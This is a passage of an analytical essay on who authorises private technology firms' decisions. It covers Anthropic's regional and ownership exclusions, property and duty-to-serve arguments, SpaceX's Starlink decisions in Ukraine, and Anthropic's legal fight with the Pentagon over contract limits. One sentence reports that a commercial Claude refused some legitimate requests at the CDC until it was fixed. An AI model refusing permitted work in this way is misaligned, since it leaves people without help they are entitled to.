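The two companies' lists also differ. *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, names Afghanistan, Myanmar, Venezuela and Yemen among the countries missing from Anthropic's list. OpenAI's list includes Afghanistan. Both companies are subject to the same American law, so that law alone cannot explain why Anthropic leaves Afghanistan out. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also has separate clauses for the regions the company has chosen to support and for exports and sanctions.

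Chinese law gave the companies a further reason for caution. Since August 2023 China has imposed content rules on generative AI services for its public, and many of these services must register with the authorities. An American company could reasonably prefer to avoid those requirements. But Anthropic's ownership rule also covers Chinese-owned firms in Singapore, where the Chinese rules do not apply. It resembles a US Treasury rule that extends sanctions to any company at least half owned by sanctioned people, except that Anthropic applied it to owners who had not been sanctioned.

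When Anthropic refused the think tank access to Mythos, American rules restricted help to Chinese military intelligence, and a lawyer would have worried about who was behind the think tank. But no export rule yet covered the model itself, so the decision was Anthropic's.

### The argument from property and free contract

Knowledge, which was the best argument for Anthropic's control of Mythos, does little to support a country list. Anthropic has no special expertise on Yemen. A company that excludes whole countries can argue instead from ownership:

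1. The company made the model with labour, computers and data that it owned or obtained by agreement.
2. Whoever makes something out of what is rightfully theirs owns it.
3. An owner may choose with whom to share a thing, as long as she violates nobody's rights.
4. Someone who is refused a sale loses nothing that was already theirs.
5. The company therefore wrongs nobody by refusing, and needs no further authority to do so.

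The philosopher Robert Nozick made the strongest version of this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that a distribution is just if people justly acquired what they hold or received it from others who did. He thought most theories of fair distribution were wrong to start with a stock of goods and ask who should get them, because "things come into the world already attached to people having entitlements over them."

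For Nozick, a customer's need does not change the seller's right to refuse. The philosopher Bernard Williams had argued that medical care should be distributed according to ill health. Nozick asked why that should bind a doctor when a gardener doesn't have to give his time to the lawns that need it most. His closest parallel to an AI developer is a medical researcher who makes a new drug from materials anyone can get and sells it only on his own terms. The patients he turns away are as ill as they were before, but he has taken nothing from them.

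If the argument works, Anthropic needs no authorisation to refuse customers, just as a baker needs none to close on Mondays, so asking who authorised it is pointless. The argument also holds whatever the owner's reasons are, so Nozick's researcher may refuse a customer out of concern for democracy or out of spite. Ownership therefore doesn't support Anthropic's claim that its exclusions serve democratic interests, which has to be assessed separately as a political judgement.

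Property law has never given owners an unlimited right to refuse people, though, and Nozick didn't either. He took one limit from John Locke, and the law sets two others.

### Whether others are worse off

Locke held that people may take things out of the common stock only where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. Nozick read this condition, known as the Lockean proviso, as a ban on making others worse off than they would be if the thing had remained unowned. On his reading, nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. The same limit applies to someone who owned one of many water holes and the rest have dried up, unless his survived because of precautions he took and not by luck.

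A frontier model passes this test easily, because a Chinese firm without Claude is no worse off than if Anthropic had never existed. Nozick allowed patents on similar grounds, but he held that a patent must not stop people who make the same invention independently, and that it should last only about as long as they would have taken. Rivals have been building their own frontier models within months. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its service to train competing models, but they do not prevent anyone from building one without it.

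G. A. Cohen, in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), objected that Nozick's test is too easy to pass because it compares people's situation only with one in which nobody owned the thing, and leaves out other forms of ownership, including joint ownership. Ghana may be better off than in a world without AI and still worse off than under an arrangement that gave it a share. This is a good objection to the proviso as a full account of fairness, but it is harder to use it to support a claim on Anthropic, because the critic has to show that the fairer arrangement would have produced a model to share.

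Unlike the researcher's drug, models that can hack could leave an excluded hospital in more danger than if nobody had built any, because attackers may later get something similar. Nozick dealt with danger separately from property, and thought that people who impose risks on others may owe them compensation. The hospital might therefore be owed free repairs and early warnings, but not necessarily the model itself.

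The proviso could apply more strictly to scarce inputs. A company that bought up most of the world's advanced chips would leave others less to build with, whereas a company that declined to sell them its model would not.

### The duty to serve all comers

For centuries, English common law, which the American colonies inherited, did not let innkeepers and common carriers choose their customers. A common carrier is a business that offers to transport goods or passengers for the public. A carrier with room had to accept any customer who could pay, unless it had a reasonable ground for refusal, such as dangerous cargo. One explanation lawyers have given for the duty is that travellers at night had nowhere else to go and innkeepers often had a local monopoly. But the duty also rested on the offer itself, because someone who invites the whole public cannot then turn away a member of it at whim.

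A 1944 case shows how much the offer matters. The Imperial Hotel in London refused to lodge Learie Constantine, a famous cricketer from Trinidad, because of his colour. He sued and won, even though he had spent the night at another hotel nearby. By this reasoning, a developer could not defend a refusal by pointing to its competitors, however quickly rival models appear.

The duty depends on whether the developer has offered its model to everyone. Anthropic never made such an offer for Mythos. It does sell Claude to the general public, but only in the countries on its list. This limit is much like a carrier's choice of routes, which the common law allowed, so a coach company that ran from London to Bristol did not have to go to York.

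The ownership rule is harder to defend this way. The developer in Poland is in a country Anthropic serves and can pay, but the company refuses her because of who employs her. Under a duty to serve, Anthropic would need a reasonable ground for refusing her. It has a plausible one, which is that her employer's government may be able to take whatever she makes with Claude. But a court, not Anthropic, would decide whether that ground was good enough and whether it applied to a small firm designing furniture.

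Courts in most places still apply the old duty to serve to only a few trades. New Jersey's supreme court went further in 1982, holding that a casino could not eject a skilled card counter without good reason because any business open to the public owes the public reasonable access. Legislatures have also imposed duties to serve on railways and telephone companies. They could do the same for AI, but a national law would mainly help customers in its own country and would not give a company in Minsk a claim against a seller in San Francisco.

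### Facilities that rivals cannot do without

Competition law sometimes compels a company to deal with its rivals. In 1912 the US Supreme Court made a group of railways that controlled the crossings into St Louis admit competing lines on fair terms. Lower courts developed the doctrine of essential facilities from such cases. In the telephone company MCI's suit against AT&T, a federal appeals court set four conditions in 1983: a monopolist controls the facility, a competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it, the monopolist denies the competitor use of it, and sharing it is feasible. The Supreme Court said in 2004 that it had never recognised the doctrine, and it declined to do so then.

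A frontier model meets, or nearly meets, the last two conditions. Anthropic's terms deny its service to anyone building a competing product, and a hosted model is easy to share, apart from the security risks. The model doesn't meet the first two conditions, because Anthropic's monopoly on Mythos's abilities, if it had one, lasted only a few weeks. An antitrust case takes years, so the monopoly would have ended long before a court ruled. That outcome is fair to a rival developer but doesn't help a bank that was exposed in May.

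European law is somewhat friendlier to claimants. In *Bronner* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a facility's owner had to share it only if it was indispensable. In 2025 the court relaxed that requirement for Google's Android Auto, software that connects phones to cars, because Google had built it for outside developers to use. AI companies also build their APIs for outsiders. But a claimant must still show that the company dominates a market, and no AI developer obviously does, since several strong ones are competing.

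The doctrine also protects only competitors, so a foreign ministry, as a customer, would have no claim. And it applies to one company at a time, whereas an excluded customer usually faces several American companies refusing the same country at once. If those companies agreed to do so, that could be an unlawful boycott, but separate decisions that coincide are generally lawful.

Refused customers turn to models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, argued that cutting foreigners off from American models advertises these alternatives. He was writing about a government order, but a company's list has the same effect. For translation or ordinary programming, an open model some months behind the frontier is a decent substitute, so exclusion does the customer little harm and the case for overriding the owner is weak.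 But a defender who must find security flaws before attackers do may not be able to wait for an open model to catch up. The property argument is least convincing during those months, and none of the three limits reliably covers that period.

### The people whose writing trained the models

Another reply is to reject the first step of the argument. Companies trained their models on books, websites and conversations by people all over the world, including in the countries they now exclude, and asked hardly any of them for permission. Labour alone does not settle who owns the result. Nozick himself asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has foolishly lost the juice.

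The defence is that learning from a text does not take it from anyone. A historian who learned everything she knows from public libraries still owns the book she writes, and the libraries have lost nothing. This is persuasive for text that people published for anyone to read, but not for material a company obtained unlawfully. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The defence is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's complaint about distillation, in which Chinese companies train their models on its model's answers without permission. Anthropic can reply that its customers accepted terms forbidding this, whereas someone who reads a public web page usually hasn't agreed to any terms.

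If the contributors do have a claim, the most likely remedy is money for the authors whose work a company wrongfully copied. A broader view, that the models draw on humanity's common inheritance, might support a tax on the profits from them, or cheap access to ordinary models in every language that helped to train them. That view would also make it harder to exclude a whole people without a good reason.

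People whose writing was used to train a model without their knowledge have a reason to share in its benefits. But this does not give them a right to a model that can break into computers, because having contributed to a model does not make a person safe to trust with its most dangerous uses. Nor does their claim pass automatically to their governments. A novelist in Shanghai may be owed something for her books, but that does not entitle China's security ministry to the model.

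### How the lists answer the five questions

Anthropic's customers accept its regional policy when they sign up, and American law authorises the exclusions it requires. Nobody acting on behalf of the excluded people authorised Anthropic's other exclusions. Nozick's argument implies that no such authorisation was needed. That position is reasonable for the sale of an ordinary chatbot, but weaker when the company says it is acting for the strategic interests of an alliance.

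The published criteria are more precise than Glasswing's were in its first months. A company can use the ownership test to work out whether it qualifies. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a test for adding a country to the list or removing one, and OpenAI does not name the countries it leaves out.

Anthropic has given serious reasons for excluding Chinese-owned companies, but those reasons apply much less obviously to Afghan shopkeepers. OpenAI gave almost no explanation for its 2024 block.

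A business customer in a dispute with Anthropic can go to an arbitrator, in Dublin for most Europeans and in San Francisco for everyone else. The arbitrator would apply a contract that lets Anthropic end it for any reason, or change its terms, on 30 days' notice, and that generally limits damages to the last year's fees. Someone Anthropic never accepted as a customer has no contract to dispute. Some users who tried to correct their identity checks told EconoTimes that the support pages kept redirecting them.

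As with Glasswing, investors and the United States government can hold the companies to account, but the people the companies exclude cannot. Competition restrains the companies somewhat, since every refusal sends a customer elsewhere. Public scrutiny restrains them less, because by 12 November Anthropic had not said how many identity checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed.

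## Starlink in Ukraine: a private owner's decisions in a war between states

Since 2022, Ukraine's army has depended heavily for its communications on Starlink, a satellite internet service from the American company SpaceX. The army has no comparable fallback, whereas most customers refused by an AI company can find a somewhat weaker model elsewhere. Starlink users connect to the satellites through a dish on the ground called a terminal. From California, SpaceX can set where a terminal works and how fast it can move before it loses its connection. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, made some of the most important of these decisions himself.

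Two days after Russia's invasion in February 2022, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, publicly asked Musk for Starlink, and Musk activated it within hours. SpaceX then supplied thousands of terminals, which helped restore communications that Russian attacks had damaged (The Record, *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*). SpaceX paid part of the cost, and governments and private donors paid much of the rest. Units at the front had few other secure networks, so they came to use Starlink to gather intelligence and direct drones, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026).

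### Crimea and Kherson

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones, guided over Starlink, towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. The drones lost their connection near the coast. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" there. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* reports Musk's reply that SpaceX had never activated Starlink in the area and so had not turned it off.

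Isaacson then corrected his account, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea and that Musk refused when they asked him to enable it. According to KTVZ, Isaacson added that Musk now said the policy predated the attack and that he had only reaffirmed it that night. The Washington Post, which had published an extract from the book, instead wrote in its correction that Musk "had already disabled" coverage within 100 kilometres of the coast, The Daily Wire reported. In both versions, Musk made the decision, and the Ukrainians did not learn where coverage ended until they needed it beyond that point.

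The other episode is more serious but less certain. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown later in September 2022, while Ukraine was retaking territory in the south. Three people familiar with the order said he told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson (Daily Asian Age, *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory*, 2025). According to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025), surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units lost the link they used for aiming. *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022* (Mishchenko, 2025) adds that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate.

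Robert Nozick's defence of owners assumes that a refusal leaves the other party no worse off than before. This is roughly true of Crimea, if the corrected account is right. It would not be true of Kherson, because a gun crew that loses its Starlink connection during a battle is worse off than one that had never relied on it and had made other arrangements.

### Domination

Ukraine's position is an example of what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls domination, regardless of what happened at Kherson. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does. His standard example is a slave who may do as she pleases all her life, but only because her kindly master allows it.

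On Pettit's account, a power holder dominates people when nothing forces it to take account of their interests and opinions. Domination ends only when the weaker party has a check it can use, such as a court, a vote or a realistic chance of leaving. A master of good character still dominates a slave, because the slave has no control over the master's character. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit extended the argument to states, which other states or private corporations can dominate.

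Pettit also writes that dominated people flatter, guess at moods and watch what they say. In 2022 a Ukrainian message asking Musk for coverage near Crimea called him "the person who is changing the world through technology". In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed Fedorov, who had become defence minister and handled relations with Musk. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a report that Musk then declined to meet Zelensky. If the dismissal was the reason, Zelensky had damaged his army's communications by changing his own cabinet.

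In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", referring to Starlink, and pledged never to do so. He may well have been sincere, but Ukraine had no way to enforce the pledge, so its army still depended on his choosing to keep it.

Even if SpaceX merely declined to help Ukraine, that may still count as interference on Pettit's account. His example is a pharmacist who, for no good reason, refuses to sell an urgently needed medicine. Ukraine's case is similar because it had come to need Starlink and had nowhere else to buy it. Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, object that a person's freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away almost no freedom. This is a real problem for Pettit's example of the kindly master, but it matters less in Ukraine, where Musk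 had already refused coverage once and, if Reuters is right, withdrawn it once, so the chance of further interference was not negligible.

### Musk's reasons

Musk has defended the Crimea decision on several grounds. In September 2023 he said that American sanctions prevented SpaceX from turning on service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have turned it on if the president had ordered him to. The United States had embargoed Crimea since 2014. If sanctions were the real obstacle, this is his best defence, because an elected government had made the rule and could grant an exception. But the embargo did not cover Kherson, and Musk gave at least as much weight to another reason.

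That reason was fear of escalation. Musk wrote that if he had agreed, SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Isaacson reports that Russia's ambassador had told Musk that an attack on Crimea would bring a nuclear response. The fear was not foolish, and American officials shared some of it that autumn. Ukraine later struck the fleet repeatedly and drove much of it out of Crimea without any nuclear response. This suggests that the ambassador was exaggerating, although Musk could not have known that in 2022.

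Musk's claim to decide is weaker under Joseph Raz's test. Running satellites gives a person no special insight into the Kremlin, so Ukraine had no reason to expect that it would do better by deferring to Musk than by judging the risk itself. Third countries also had a stake in avoiding nuclear war, which is a good argument against leaving the decision to Ukraine alone, but it does little to justify leaving it to the head of a satellite company who had heard the threat from one side's ambassador.

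He also says that Starlink is a civilian service. According to *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026), SpaceX's website describes it as "not designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry". In October 2026 Musk described the limit as "civilian or defensive use", which would allow drones that shoot down other drones, though the website's wording seems to exclude them. SpaceX had tolerated military drones on the network for years, and users get little protection from a rule that the owner can enforce or ignore as he likes.

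A private person may refuse to take part in an attack, and Pettit's argument does not oblige Musk to help sink a fleet. But he did owe Ukraine notice of where Starlink coverage ended. Publishing that boundary would have shown Russian commanders where they were safe, but SpaceX could have told Kyiv privately, and Ukraine could then have planned a different attack or none.

Even if all three of Musk's reasons were sound, they would justify his decision but give Ukraine no check on the next one. A decision in Ukraine's favor shows this better than the refusals do. By the end of 2025, Russian forces were attaching smuggled terminals to attack drones. In late January 2026, one such drone reached central Kyiv, and Fedorov took evidence of the Russian use to Musk, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. SpaceX quickly did what Ukraine wanted, but Ukraine had to persuade Musk first.

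### What replaced his discretion

American senators objected in September 2023 that no government official had made the Crimea decision. Jack Reed said that no private citizen could "have the last word" on American national security, Fortune (2023) reported. Reed was asking for an American check on such decisions, not a Ukrainian one.

In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. The New York Times reported that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they worked. In December 2024 a further contract gave 2,500 existing terminals access to Starshield, an encrypted military version of Starlink, bringing the total to 3,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024). Most of Ukraine's tens of thousands of terminals remained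 outside these contracts.

A contract like this can give a company authority it lacks on its own. American law entitles the Pentagon to decide how to use a service it pays for. When SpaceX changes coverage on the Pentagon's instructions, the decision is the Pentagon's, an official has to answer for it to Congress, and there should be a record of who ordered what. But the Pentagon can't delegate more authority than it has. Its authority over its purchases comes from Americans, and Ukrainians did not vote for it.

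The measures of February 2026 gave Ukraine a larger part in deciding who could use Starlink. SpaceX first blocked terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres per hour. On 5 February, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, it cut off every terminal that was not on a "whitelist" of registered devices. Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, although the cut-off was probably not the only cause. Some Ukrainian units with unregistered private terminals also lost service. Ukrainian soldiers register their terminals through the army's battlefield software, and civilians register theirs through public service centres or a government website, according to The Insider. Ukrainian officials decide which terminals belong on the list, but SpaceX still controls whether a terminal can connect.

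Ukraine had no such role in deciding where registered terminals worked. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk allowed them in occupied Ukraine but not in Russia, and that Zelensky asked President Donald Trump in July 2026 to help change that. Trump did not commit to helping. In late August the Financial Times reported that Musk was open to the idea but considered it the White House's decision, whereas sources told The Kyiv Independent that he still opposed it.

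### October 2026

On the night of 13 October, drones with Starshield terminals began losing their connections above about 160 kilometres per hour, and the next day the limit fell to 60 to 80, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Ukraine had received no warning. One army corps reported connection losses of 10 to 20 seconds, and at least one drone unit cancelled missions. Slower drones were easier for the Russians to shoot down, and the limits also hampered Ukraine's interceptors against Russian attack drones.

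At the time, the Trump administration was pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order to slow Starshield had come from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). A senior official said the president had made no such request. Musk wrote that the government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limits were up to the military and ultimately the president. Administration officials had said the government did not control SpaceX, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that the Pentagon had directed the change.

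The limits ended on 24 October. That day Musk accused Ukraine of using the ordinary commercial service for offensive strikes and wrote, "That loophole was closed last week." He did not say who had closed it. Ukraine disputed the accusation.

If the Reuters report is right, the contract worked as designed in that an elected government, not a businessman, made the decision. But a written record is also meant to stop the parties from blaming each other, and it failed to do that. Ukraine was hardly better off, since it had depended on Musk's view of nuclear war in 2022 and depended on the White House's view of diesel prices in 2026. A donor may attach conditions to a gift, but Ukraine could not plan around a limit imposed overnight, as it could have with a condition announced in advance.

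### Satellites and AI models

As with Starlink, the provider of a hosted AI model can restrict it remotely and without warning after the customer has come to rely on it. A government contract would have similar limits. A foreign ministry that used an American model through an American agency would know which official to call, but it would have no say in the terms. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was also mainly about contract terms, although the customer in that case was the company's own government.

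Starlink is least comparable to advanced AI in how hard it is to replace. A rival to Starlink needs a large fleet of satellites and years of launches, whereas rival AI models have appeared within months, and an army can download some of them. Dependence on a single AI company should therefore usually be weaker and shorter than dependence on Starlink.

Losing Starlink also does different damage from losing an AI model. A drone that loses its connection in flight may miss its target or crash. A security team that loses its model still knows which flaws it found and keeps the repairs it made, but a network that relies on the model for live defence could be harmed as badly as the drone.

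An AI developer can control how customers use its service more precisely than SpaceX can. SpaceX can restrict a terminal by its location, speed or registration without reading the traffic. An AI developer's computers have to process the content of each request, so the developer can block help with an attack and still help the same customer repair a hospital's network. It may also learn a lot about a foreign ministry's worries from the ministry's requests.

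### Who answered to Ukraine

Ukraine accepted Starlink and badly needed it, but nothing authorised Musk to decide which operations its army could carry out. American officials have had authority over the contracted terminals under American law since 2023. Only the whitelist gives Ukraine's government a formal part in deciding who gets service.

The whitelist also has the clearest criteria. The boundary near Crimea was unknown even to the army it constrained, and Musk's account of what the commercial service allows does not match SpaceX's website. Musk has readily given reasons for his decisions, though mostly afterwards. The White House gave no reasons for the October limits because it denied that the president had ordered them.

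Ukraine's only recourse was to lobby. Its officials called the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and Zelensky complained in public. Its defence ministry credited the restoration to "direct dialogue" and Zelensky's firm stance, according to Ravid (2026), in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*. A country with less support in Congress might have waited longer.

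The little accountability that exists is to Americans, and Ukraine's parliament has no power to demand SpaceX's records of the disruptions. Anadolu's *US senators seek Pentagon watchdog probe into reported Starshield disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) reports that nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether officials had approved the disruptions or known of them in advance, and stressed the danger to American personnel in Ukraine. The inspector general declined, calling it a contractual matter, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). Two of the senators, Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, then gave Musk until 30 November to confirm that SpaceX had kept its records, according to YAC News' *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (2026).

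## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a company refuses its own government

Ukraine could only lobby the company its army depended on, but the United States Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has legal powers over its suppliers. In early 2026 it used those powers against Anthropic, which had refused to drop two conditions from its contracts.

### How the two sides fell out

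American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The most detailed public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms to let these agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. It did not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision.

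In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal decisions and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier setting limits at all, and on 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

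Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that many other vendors had never raised them, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

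Amodei wrote on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal papers on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the four-page memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" in their continuing contract negotiations.

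### What the designation does in law

A supply-chain designation lets the government exclude a company's products from certain purchases, including purchases by government contractors. It is not a criminal penalty, and it does not stop the company from selling to everyone else. Hegseth relied on two laws, which define the risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
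|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Which court heard the case | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

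Under the 2010 law, the secretary must first determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. The exclusion covers sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. An aircraft maker could not build Claude into a targeting system for the Pentagon, but could still use it to write marketing brochures.

Hegseth's announcement would have forbidden the brochures too. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what their association with it might mean for them.

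### The California ruling

Anthropic sued on 9 March both in California and in the appeals court in Washington, because only the appeals court can hear challenges under the 2018 law. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures on 26 March, and in August she ruled against the government on nearly every claim.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The contracts had contained the two restrictions for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and raised no security concern. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment the day after Amodei's public statement, before anyone had prepared the legal findings for it.

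She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply, since it could easily have corrected a basic mistake in the memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not alter, shut down or observe a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government's lawyers stopped relying on that warning and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every version before using it and decides when to install one.

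Finally, she held that an open disagreement about contract terms is not the sabotage by an adversary that Congress had in mind in 2010. She did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and wrote that it was free to choose its supplier.

### The appeals ruling and the request for a rehearing

The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a conflict. Its final decision, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), depended largely on the meaning of the verb "manipulate" in the 2018 law. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the word requires no bad motive. They did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the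 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch. But the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use the same version for ever. The judges treated the lack of early notice as harmless because Anthropic later put its case to Hegseth, who rejected it in June. They also found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because it advocated AI safety.

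Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed beside "sabotage", must involve deception, and that Congress did not intend to cover a contractor who honestly enforces a restriction the government dislikes. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) adds that under the majority's reading, a vendor's ordinary licence terms can make it count as a security risk. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but its reading of the definition is hard to fault.

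The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition. The rulings differ on motive, perhaps partly because Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, which went far beyond what a disputed contract term could explain. The exclusion under the 2018 law was narrower, so it is easier to believe that the Pentagon would have adopted it even if Amodei had kept quiet. But Michael's complaint about the press was part of the reasoning for that exclusion too.

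On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day Morse predicted, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. While the petition is pending, the label stands, and defence contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

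### The argument from elected control of force

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Behind the insult is a serious argument:

1. A state that uses force acts in the name of all its citizens and exposes all of them to the consequences.
2. Such decisions should therefore belong to people whom the citizens can remove, acting within laws that an elected legislature has passed.
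3. A model that the armed forces rely on affects which operations they can carry out.
4. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses of the model rules out operations that elected officials might choose, though no voter can remove the supplier.
5. The supplier should therefore leave lawful uses to those officials, or not sell them the model.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon but grants that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business." He objects to a vendor supplying a critical system while keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it.

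But selling with conditions leaves officials more options than not selling at all, so the fourth step cannot be the whole complaint. The extra danger is that an army may come to rely on a tool and then run into the limit at a bad moment. Something like this happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, where a commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests until Anthropic fixed the problem. At the court hearing in May, Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a good reason for careful testing and a second supplier, but a weaker reason to object to a written limit that both sides had known about from the start. Ukraine had no such limit to plan around off Crimea.

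The argument also works better for war than for domestic surveillance. Voters can punish a government that fights badly. But the argument's second step depends on elections as a check on the government, and that check becomes less reliable if the government can watch its critics and opponents on a large scale.

"Elected control" includes control by Congress, not just by the defence secretary. Congress decided when he may exclude a supplier and what he must first explain to Congress. Lin found that Hegseth's notices to congressional committees left out the explanation the 2010 law requires. Anyone who wants elected officials to make these decisions should object to that omission too.

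### The argument from conscience

Amodei's phrase about good conscience points to a different argument:

1. Someone who knowingly supplies the means for a wrong shares responsibility for it.
2. Nobody is therefore bound to supply the means for what she sincerely believes to be wrong, unless she has promised to or others would suffer grave harm without her.
3. A state that she refuses can buy from someone else or make the thing itself.
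4. She may therefore refuse, and the state may take its business elsewhere but may not punish her.

Even if a company cannot have a conscience, its executives and engineers can, and they would have to do the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse, and the Pentagon continued with other suppliers.

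It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's refusal was a matter of conscience. Its case against autonomous weapons rested largely on Claude's unreliability, which a developer is well placed to judge from its knowledge of the model. That argument would no longer hold once a model became reliable enough, but the objection to mass surveillance would, because a more capable model makes such surveillance worse.

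### Declining and steering

The argument from conscience protects a person who refuses to take part in something, but it gives her no right to control what others do without her. A pacifist may refuse to carry a rifle, for example, but she may not stop others from carrying one. The philosopher John Rawls drew a related distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) between civil disobedience, which aims to change the law, and conscientious refusal, which may aim only to avoid taking part in what the law requires.

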